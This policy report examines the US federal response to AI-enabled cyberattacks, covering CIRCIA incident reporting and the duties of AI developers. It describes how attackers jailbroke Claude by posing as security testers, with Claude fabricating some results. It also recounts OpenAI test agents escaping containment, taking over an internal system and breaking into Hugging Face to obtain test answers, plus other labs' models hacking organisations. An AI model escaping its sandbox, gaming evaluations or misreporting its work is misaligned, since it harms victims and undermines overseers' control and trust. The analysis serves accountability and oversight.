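# Policy options for the US federal response to AI-enabled cyberattacks

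## How AI changes cyberattacks, and which federal bodies can respond

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a computer intrusion in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person directs it. The system may search a program for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, or move through a victim's network looking for data to steal. Criminals and foreign intelligence services have long done all of this with human labour and simpler tools. AI agents, which are models that take many steps on a computer to reach a goal, can now do much of it. Software companies use the same abilities to find and fix flaws in their own products. The US federal government has to protect its own large networks as well as the country's power companies, hospitals and banks, most of which it does not own.

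### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something they don't have permission to do. Vulnerabilities were the starting point for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), ahead of stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time.

The program that a hospital's staff use to connect from home may contain a flaw that has gone unnoticed for years. If an outside researcher finds it first, she normally tells the program's maker in private and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before she publishes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the private period is the embargo. The maker writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and usually releases it on the day the flaw becomes public under a CVE number, the standard identifier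 for known vulnerabilities.

If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is no embargo. The attacker writes an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, and attacks until somebody notices. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers are already using it when it becomes public. The danger continues after publication, because every other attacker then knows where to look. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an older study of 18 zero-days, based on records from 11 million computers, in which the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

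A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it, so the hospital's exposure window runs from when attackers have an exploit until the hospital has installed the patch. Suppose attackers have the exploit on 1 March, the maker releases a patch on 10 March and the hospital installs it on 22 April. The window is 52 days, of which the maker accounts for nine and the hospital for 43. The dates are invented, but both periods match reported medians. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), an analysis of 937 zero-day records, gives a median of nine days (and a mean of 34) for the first period, known as the zero-day window, and Verizon reports a median of 43 days for organisations to finish patching.

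Once inside, the attacker still has to map the network, collect passwords, reach more valuable machines, and copy or encrypt the data on them.

### Where AI has saved time

Of the steps in a cyberattack, AI has most changed finding flaws and writing exploits. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find a flaw in a large program and produce a working exploit with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) gathers the independent tests. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated corporate network takeover in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On ExploitBench, a US government test of exploit writing, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's strongest model at the time and 21.4 for a leading Chinese model. Developers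 have since released stronger models.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave a group of large US firms early access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Mosk compared those firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and they took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them. AI has therefore sped up the discovery of flaws without slowing repairs, at least among some of the world's richest software makers.

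Organisations have become slower to install patches. More than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the federal list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The share was 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. The security firm Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for the study, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). The data cover 2025, so the slowdown began before Mythos Preview existed.

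Patches are also slow to reach phones. *Aftershock* (2026) traces fixes for flaws in Linux, which Android is built on, from the original fix to downstream versions. Across 397 pairs of a flaw and a downstream version, the median exposure was at least 71 days. In the eight cases that the researchers could follow to a patched device, every patch took more than 60 days to reach users, and half took more than 180. AI can write a patch quickly, but hospital staff still have to test it and find a time when the system can go down. None of these datasets shows evidence that AI has shortened the testing and scheduling.

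### How fast attackers strike

Much of the alarm about AI is based on time-to-exploit, the time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack that uses it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces the most dramatic figures, from a website called the Zero Day Clock, in which the median falls from 771 days for 2018 to zero for 2025 and 2026.

That series is weak evidence. Jericho, a blogger who works on a competing database, objected in *Zero Day Clock* (2026) that almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018, and that the site confused the date of an attack with the date an exploit became available. The site also treated the date of the CVE entry as the date of disclosure, though disclosure can come much earlier. It counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while Jericho's database had 89. An earlier description of the Zero Day Clock method shows that it once counted demonstration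 code on a public website as an exploit, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack. A flaw published in 2025 has not yet been public for 771 days, so if the yearly medians group flaws by year of publication, as the site's other curves do, recent years can include only flaws that were exploited quickly. *Certifying Ghosts* concedes that the data do not prove AI caused the fall.

Google's incident responders report a different figure for 2025, a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets as exploitation routinely beginning before a patch exists. But the mean combines zero-days with flaws that attackers began exploiting after the patch, so a change in the mix can move it even if no attacker works faster. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

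Catalogues that record dated evidence for each flaw give a less alarming picture. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026 to one of the largest, kept by the security company VulnCheck. The median time between publication and first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws under attack on or before publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days, in line with Garrity's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, even though the total number of newly published flaws had grown 45% in six months.

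Mosk merged VulnCheck's catalogue with the federal one and followed the Glasswing firms' products to late October 2026. The share of newly published flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws and attackers did not use the additional ones. Attackers still used about 6.5 of each month's flaws within three months, about the same as before the launch. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, since only thirteen firms had access, and the counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Garrity's results are not independent support, because both analyses use VulnCheck's records.

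Records of when flaws were exploited and patched are often unreliable or incomplete. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, checked 3,758 exploited flaws against open records. For 2,401 of them, the "exploitation date" was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and fewer than one in six had a dated patch. They could establish that the recorded fix came after the recorded exploitation in only 59 cases, with a median gap of 7.6 days. In their first attempt, two fifths of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when exploit code was published.

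The available records are too poor to justify basing a deadline on the claim in Verizon's announcement that AI has accelerated attacks "from months to hours". According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's own researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to worsen the problem. A safer reading is that attackers were already quick to exploit the flaws they cared about. Among exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products from January 2024 to March 2026, 57% were under attack by the day they were published. When fixes take 43 days to install, cutting the time an attacker needs from two days to two hours makes little difference.

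### The espionage campaign of 2025

The main public source on who, or what, carried out an attack is a case study, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Catalogues of software flaws do not record this information. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

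The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They had also built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks, none of which looked malicious on its own. After an operator entered a target, Claude scanned the network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found, mostly with freely available tools. People stepped in to make decisions such as whether to attack and what to steal. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

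It also reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude supplied passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

Critics questioned Anthropic's evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the same intruder, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had intervened. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human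 work* includes both comments and replies from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein said that the company had shared indicators privately. He agreed that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Tiffany Saade, a Cisco researcher, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model unless they wanted someone to notice. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that he told a US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were playing him.

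The 80 to 90% figure therefore calls for caution. It is the company's own estimate, it excludes the work of building the framework, and nobody outside the company can recompute it. These objections are weaker against the narrower claim that a few people with ordinary tools ran many intrusions at once. Klein's figure of a ten-person team is more useful for policy because the change it measures is a saving in labour, not a new kind of attack.

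### Who can act, and with what legal force

Federal bodies differ less in how much they know about cyberattacks than in whom they can oblige to do anything.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Anyone within its terms, companies included | CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents |
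| Regulation | An agency using power that a statute gives it | Those whom the statute covers | The detailed reporting rules that CIRCIA tells CISA to write |
| Directive to agencies | The president, or an agency with that power | Federal agencies | CISA's patching deadlines for civilian agencies |
| Grant | An agency, with money from Congress | Recipients, who accept its conditions | Federal money for state and local cyber defence |
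| Voluntary programme | An agency and its partners | Nobody, unless they sign an agreement | Government testing of AI models before release |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can order civilian agencies to patch software flaws. Garrity notes that a 2026 directive gives them as little as three days to fix the most dangerous ones. CISA has no general power to give a private hospital the same order, but it offers companies warnings, scans and advice.

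The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and maintains the National Vulnerability Database, but is not a regulator. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but did not cover every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

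The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications intelligence and helps secure military and classified systems. It may know about an attacker long before the victim does, but secrecy limits what it can share. The National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates strategy among agencies but has no authority to command them.

Treasury is the federal government's main link to banks on cybersecurity, and it can use sanctions to freeze the US assets of foreign hackers. The Justice Department prosecutes intruders, mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and can seize the servers they use with a court's permission. It can do less against intruders who live in countries that will not extradite them.

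Only Congress can appropriate money, shield companies from lawsuits for sharing information, or create new duties for private companies where existing law gives agencies no power to impose them.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, works within those limits and itself imposes no duties on software makers, hospitals or AI developers. Section 1 sets a policy of collaboration with industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen federal systems and CISA to widen access to defensive tools for states, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals. It also directs Treasury to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which launched in July as Gold Eagle, and orders a search for usable grant money and more hiring of specialists. Section 3 provides for a classified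 test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access, and it cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 makes the whole order subject to existing law and available funds, and creates no rights enforceable in court.

### Four tasks

A federal response has to do four things. The government must learn of attacks, which it cannot do reliably while the company whose model the attackers used may know more about a campaign than anyone else. It must get flaws fixed, which requires patches to be installed as well as released. It must protect organizations that cannot protect themselves, such as a small water utility that has no security staff and could not act on a three-day deadline. It must also slow attackers' access to capable models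 so that defenders can use the same abilities first.

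## Making victims report attacks

A private company that finds an intruder in its network usually has no duty to tell CISA. It may have to tell a regulator, its investors or the people whose data the intruder took, but those duties come from dozens of separate laws, and no agency receives all the reports. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to require critical infrastructure companies to report attacks to CISA. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had raised doubts about relying on victims to come forward, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and in November 2026 that rule was still awaiting White House approval.

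### What CIRCIA requires

The statute, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets the deadlines and the legal protections but leaves CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents count. CISA answered both questions provisionally in a proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024).

The proposal applies to organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Any company above the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry would have to report. Many other organisations would have to report even if they fall below that limit, including hospitals with at least 100 beds, small rural hospitals with "critical access" status, water systems serving more than 3,300 people, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, and school districts with at least 1,000 students. The largest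 of these groups is about 72,000 defence contractors, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

These organisations would report only "substantial" incidents. An incident is substantial if it exposes, corrupts or locks up a large part of the victim's data or systems, seriously affects the safety of the victim's operations, or stops the victim from doing business. If the intruder came in through a cloud provider, another outside service or a compromised supplier, unauthorised access alone is enough. Failed attempts, tests the owner requested and mere threats of disruption do not count.

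This definition limits what the government could learn from the reports about AI-enabled attacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, only the few organisations that the attackers broke into could have been required to report it, and only if CIRCIA covered them. Anthropic would not have had to report, because the attackers misused its model without breaking into its systems. Covering such misuse would require a separate reporting duty for AI developers.

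A victim must report an incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. The clock does not start when the intruder gets in, and an odd log entry may not start it either. The statute bars CISA from setting an earlier deadline. A victim that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to count as a substantial incident. If the victim pays within the first 72 hours, it may instead file one joint report on the incident and the payment by the 72-hour deadline.

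The report gives the dates of the incident, the systems affected, the products and versions whose flaws the attacker exploited, the attacker's techniques and the defences in place, as far as the victim knows them. It also includes technical traces and samples of any malware. An insurer, law firm or incident-response company can file it for the victim. The victim must promptly report any substantial new facts until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also keep logs, forensic images and messages from the attackers for two years after its last required report, though it need not create records it never had.

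Companies worry that a report will help regulators or opposing lawyers. The U.S. Code therefore exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests at every level of government and keeps them out of evidence, along with any drafts written solely to prepare them. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing. A regulator cannot punish the victim using information that it obtained solely from a report, unless it lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by filing with CISA. Customers can still sue over the intrusion and demand the underlying logs. Prosecutors can also use reports to pursue the attackers.

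If CISA suspects that a victim has not reported an attack, its director first asks for information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, the director can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can then go to court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. CISA may share what it learns through a subpoena with regulators and prosecutors, so a company that waits to be subpoenaed loses some of the protection that reporting gives. Federal contractors also risk exclusion from future contracts.

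CIRCIA seems to give CISA weaker enforcement powers than Emil Sayegh, the chief executive of the security firm CyberSheath, expects. Poireault quotes him as saying that the law will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority", but the enforcement section of the U.S. Code sets no fine for a late or missing report, and the director must sign each subpoena personally. None of the section's enforcement powers applies to state, local, tribal or territorial government bodies. A city-owned water utility, for example, would have to report, but CISA could not make it do so.

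### One attack on a water utility

Suppose a water utility serving 20,000 people discovers an intrusion at 8:00 on Monday. The intruder has encrypted the computers that run billing and customer service, so the staff know at once that the incident is substantial. The utility pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday. Its deadlines under the proposed rule and the other federal and state requirements would be as follows.

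| Report | Recipient | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | CISA | Thursday 8:00 | CIRCIA rule in force |
| Ransom payment report | CISA | Thursday 12:00 | CIRCIA rule in force |
| Joint report, replacing both of the above | CISA | Thursday 8:00 | Utility's choice |
| Follow-up report | CISA | Promptly | Substantial new facts |
| Contractor's report | The agency that awarded the contract | Thursday 8:00 | Intruder reached sensitive federal data; rule still pending |
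| Public disclosure | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Friday | Utility is a listed company and judges on Monday that the incident matters to investors |
| Data breach notice | State authorities, affected customers or both | Varies by state | Intruder took personal data |

The utility pays 52 hours after discovering the attack, so it can use the joint report. It then files one form instead of two, but has to report the payment four hours sooner. If the utility had already reported the incident on Tuesday, it would have until noon on Thursday to report the payment in a follow-up.

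The start of the clock could be disputed. If the staff saw only a strange login at 8:00 and did not find the encrypted machines until 16:00, the incident report and the joint report would both be due on Thursday at 16:00. The joint report could then arrive 28 hours after the payment. A utility that is unsure should record when it reached its conclusion and why.

CISA would have 24 hours to share the report with the federal agency responsible for the sector, which for water is the Environmental Protection Agency. CIRCIA does not require the utility to call the FBI, but the report must name any law enforcement agency already involved. A city-owned utility would not normally have to make an SEC disclosure. Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, every report to CISA in the table is voluntary.

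### From the 2024 proposal to the White House

CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, and the statute gave it 18 months to finish the rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies objected that the rule would cover too many of them, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, demand sensitive information and do little to reduce duplication with other rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and then a May 2026 target.

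In February 2026 the agency announced a new round of public meetings for March and early April. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security delayed the meetings, and CISA held them from 15 to 18 June, after a new notice in the Federal Register (2026). On 3 July the administration set September as the new target. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned clients that the final text could materially change the rule's scope.

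CISA sent the final rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget on 1 October. The text is not public. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that the office has often cleared such drafts within a few weeks, and that companies could still ask for meetings to argue for changes. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending almost six weeks later, and there is no sign that it has been published since. The duty to report may not begin on publication, because the rule sets its own effective dates.

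### What the rule would cost

CISA estimated in 2024 that the proposal would affect 316,244 organisations and cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033. Industry would pay $1.4 billion of that, or about $4,400 per organisation ($400 a year), and the federal government would pay the remaining $1.2 billion.

The average is a poor guide for an individual company. CISA expected 210,525 reports over the whole period, so at least a third of the organisations would never file one. They would still have to read the rule and work out whether it applied to them. That work is the largest cost to industry in CISA's estimate, ahead of record-keeping and reporting. Shortening the form would therefore save less than reducing the number of organisations that have to study the rule.

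Each report costs the government about $5,700 to receive, analyse and share. CISA's summary describes the benefits but puts no dollar value on them. It gives the annualised cost as $244.6 million, discounting future costs at 2% a year, so the reports would have to prevent roughly that much damage each year to pay for themselves. A national programme could plausibly prevent that much, but nobody has shown that mandatory reports would do so.

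### Whom to cover, and how quickly they should report

Critics of the proposal tend to conflate its cost to industry with the number of reports CISA would have to read. The cost depends largely on how many organisations the rule covers, so narrower coverage would address companies' objections to the expense of studying it. A stricter definition of an incident would address concerns about a flood of trivial reports, because the definition largely determines how many reports CISA receives.

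AI strengthens the case for a broad reporting requirement. If a few people can do the work of a ten-person team, smaller organisations become worth attacking. The proposal omits most water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, so an attacker could practise on them without CISA receiving a report. These utilities could report voluntarily and receive similar legal protection, but those with no security staff may never recognise the intrusion.

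A strict definition also carries a risk, because it could leave CISA with too little information to learn much about attackers. The electricity industry's reliability standard requires power companies to report certain cyber incidents. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by a consultant who works with utilities, notes that the standard produced sixteen reports in its first four years, and that none described an incident serious enough to meet its main definition. Either the grid had very few serious incidents in that period or the definition excludes nearly all of them.

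The 72-hour deadline has spread through federal rules despite limited evidence for that choice. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026), an industry source says it was largely a policy decision, made after long consultation rather than a study of what works best.

Starks was reporting on a pending rule for contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", such as Social Security numbers or details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A January 2025 draft would have given them eight hours to report a breach and required them to report suspected breaches too. The June 2026 version allows 72 hours and no longer requires them to report suspected breaches. The Aerospace Industries Association still called the deadline difficult and costly, and asked for 30 days.

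A 30-day deadline is too long if the purpose is to warn others, because attackers would have weeks to reach the next victim. With an eight-hour deadline, staff would be writing a report before they knew what had happened. A brief first report within 72 hours, with details to follow, is a reasonable compromise, and CIRCIA allows for this by requiring only the information available at the time.

Better detection would save more time than a tighter reporting deadline, because the deadline starts only when the victim notices the attack. If an intruder goes unnoticed for three weeks, cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 24 reduces the total delay from 24 days to 22.

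The contractor rule also shows that two rules with the same deadline in hours can still differ. Its clock starts when a contractor discovers unauthorised access to the protected data, while CIRCIA's starts when a victim reasonably believes it has suffered a substantial incident. A contractor could therefore have to file one report but not the other. Contractors also complain that agencies do not always mark the data, so they may not know that the rule applies.

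The government has more leverage over contractors than over other victims. Contractors that fail to meet the rule's security standards could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that deceive it. Procurement lawyers told Starks that the rule could arrive by the end of 2026 and will probably arrive by the end of President Trump's term.

### One form or several

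CIRCIA adds a reporting requirement without removing any existing one. The law lets CISA excuse a victim that already sends another agency similar information on a similar timetable, but only once the two agencies have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. Without an agreement, the victim must file twice, even though the law requires the other agency to forward its report to CISA within 24 hours.

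The amount of duplication depends on what one counts. In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. Of these, 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 37 agencies issued the regulations, and the 80 contain 125 distinct requirements.

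But those requirements cover security plans and audits as well as incidents, so the total overstates what a victim has to file during an attack. Ampyx Cyber points out that only two of the 19 regulations GAO assigns to energy require incident reports. Energy companies also fall under rules written for other sectors, though. A better measure is CISA's 2024 count of more than three dozen federal requirements to report incidents, although no single company is subject to all of them.

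GAO has also asked companies directly, and it published the results of its third industry panel on 28 September 2026. Representatives of the financial sector said a credit union might have to report a single incident to its regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours and to the SEC within four business days, with a different definition for each. The evidence is detailed but narrow, because the panel had six members, met for three hours and included nobody from municipal utilities. Its two energy members came from associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers.

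The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* raises doubts about merging the rules, because it is unclear how many facilities face overlapping requirements and a single rule could lose information that matters to one sector. A bank regulator and a grid operator do need different facts, but a common set of questions with a short supplement for each regulator would collect them without making the victim describe the attack several times. The electricity industry offers a small example, since companies can already use a Department of Energy form to meet the industry's reliability standard as well.

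The harder problem is that only Congress can make an agency give up its own reporting form if it declines to do so. The National Cyber Director leads efforts to align federal rules, but progress has been limited, according to HSToday's *GAO: Federal Cybersecurity Rules Create Potentially Duplicative Reporting Requirements*. The White House made alignment a priority again in its March 2026 cyber strategy. CIRCIA created a council of agencies for the same purpose but gave it no power to change any agency's rules, and CISA's rule cannot override another agency's.

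In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Some members of an earlier GAO panel also expected the rule to help streamline others. The test of both hopes, when the final text appears, will be how many agreements CISA has signed with other agencies, because without them most victims will have to file an additional report.

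### Whether to ask about AI

CISA's 2024 proposal contains no question about AI. The agency could add one without rewriting the rule, because the proposal lets it request further information through its web form.

CISA revised its existing reporting form on 9 November 2026. The form now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. It also records the attacker's actions using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods. Standard terms make it easier to see that two reports describe the same campaign. Mascellino's account mentions no question about AI. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, so the form is voluntary for everyone else. CISA has not said whether it will use the form for CIRCIA.

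Asking victims to answer yes or no on whether an attacker used AI would produce mostly guesses. Victims see connections, commands and files, and speed alone doesn't prove AI use, since a conventional script can also test thousands of passwords in a minute. Some behavior may hint at AI. An AI agent may try credentials it has invented, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign, or adapt its commands to each error message faster than a person could type. Malware may contain instructions written for a language model or contact an AI company's servers. These hints don't show how much of the work the AI did, and an attacker who uses AI only to write an exploit beforehand may leave no sign of it.

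Victims also have a motive to say that the attacker used AI, because a breach looks more excusable if the attacker had a powerful new tool. If CISA published a count of these answers, the count would partly reflect publicity about AI.

CISA could more usefully ask what the victim observed and allow "unknown" as an answer. It could request the times of the attacker's commands, the number of machines attacked at once and copies of any scripts. Victims would already have to keep much of this information for two years. Analysts could later compare it with the records of an AI company that had found the same attacker among its users.

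### Would the reports be worth having?

The main argument for requiring victims to report attacks is that no victim can see a whole campaign. A hospital that finds a stolen password and a water utility that finds an unfamiliar program may each think the matter minor. If both report what they found, CISA might notice that the same server was behind both intrusions and warn others. Anthropic could connect the intrusions of 2025 because they all ran through its service. If the attackers had run a model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen the intrusions, and victims' reports would have been among the few ways to connect them.

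Reports would also improve the poor data on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. A CIRCIA report would give the date the incident began, rather than the date a catalogue listed the flaw, and would name the product and version the attacker exploited. Victims will sometimes get these details wrong, but even rough dates from thousands of incidents would help CISA set patching deadlines.

Opponents reply that victims must report while they are busy responding to the attack. A large bank can assign a lawyer to the report, but at a small utility the person restoring the computers may also have to fill in the form. CISA can reduce the burden by accepting incomplete first reports and letting outsiders file them, though hiring an outsider costs money. A short first form, with a telephone line for victims whose systems are down, would help more than another extension of the deadline.

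Some companies object that the reports themselves are dangerous. Together, they would show how critical infrastructure defends itself and which weaknesses attackers have found, so foreign intelligence services would want to steal them. The statute requires CISA to protect the reports to at least the government's "moderate" security standard and to remove victims' names before sharing information outside government. CISA could reduce the risk further by collecting less detail about defences that played no part in the attack.

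The most serious objection is that nobody will read the reports. CISA estimates that it will receive 210,525 of them through 2033, which would be about 26,000 a year, or 72 a day, even if the rule had taken effect in January 2026. The law requires CISA to review each report immediately and to send out anonymised warnings where they would help, but its staffing is uncertain and it may not have enough analysts. AI could sort the reports and group similar ones, but a person would still have to decide whether a pattern was real and whom to warn.

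Once the rule is in force, CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports, the trends in them and the known uses of the information. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, since it can rise because attacks have increased or because more victims comply. Congress should also ask how many reports led to a warning and how many hours CISA took to send each one.

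## Making AI developers report incidents and answer for damage

CIRCIA puts the duty to report on victims, but a victim often cannot tell who attacked it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to tell the victim or the government when its agents break into another organization's systems.

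### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test in which models tried to find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with attacks, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents got out onto the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

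The damage seems to have been limited. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign they had altered the public models and datasets its users download. Hugging Face had already complained to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

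The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows when each company knew what.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts that system down |
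| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

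OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected the two investigations, so a legal deadline for notifying victims would have saved little time here. The longer delay came earlier, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. If developers had to report containment failures within 72 hours, even those that harm nobody outside the company, OpenAI's report on its 5 July discovery would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A federal analyst probably would not have acted on it in three days, but having to write the report might have made OpenAI's managers look harder at what their staff had found.

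OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The assignment covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so it left out the warnings of May and June. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. He sent the company 16 questions (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

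*A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) lists similar cases that other developers then found. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics 98 days earlier, on 18 June. The agent saw no personal information, but the prime minister said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident.

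On 25 September OpenAI added that its agents had used the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though they took only public information. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried at the September hearing that companies may never publicly report many such incidents, and Google's four months of silence suggests that his concern is justified.

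### Customers' attacks and the developer's own

AI developers could be required to report two kinds of incidents, which call for different rules. In the first, a customer uses the developer's model to attack somebody, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025. In the second, the developer's own system attacks somebody with no customer involved, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

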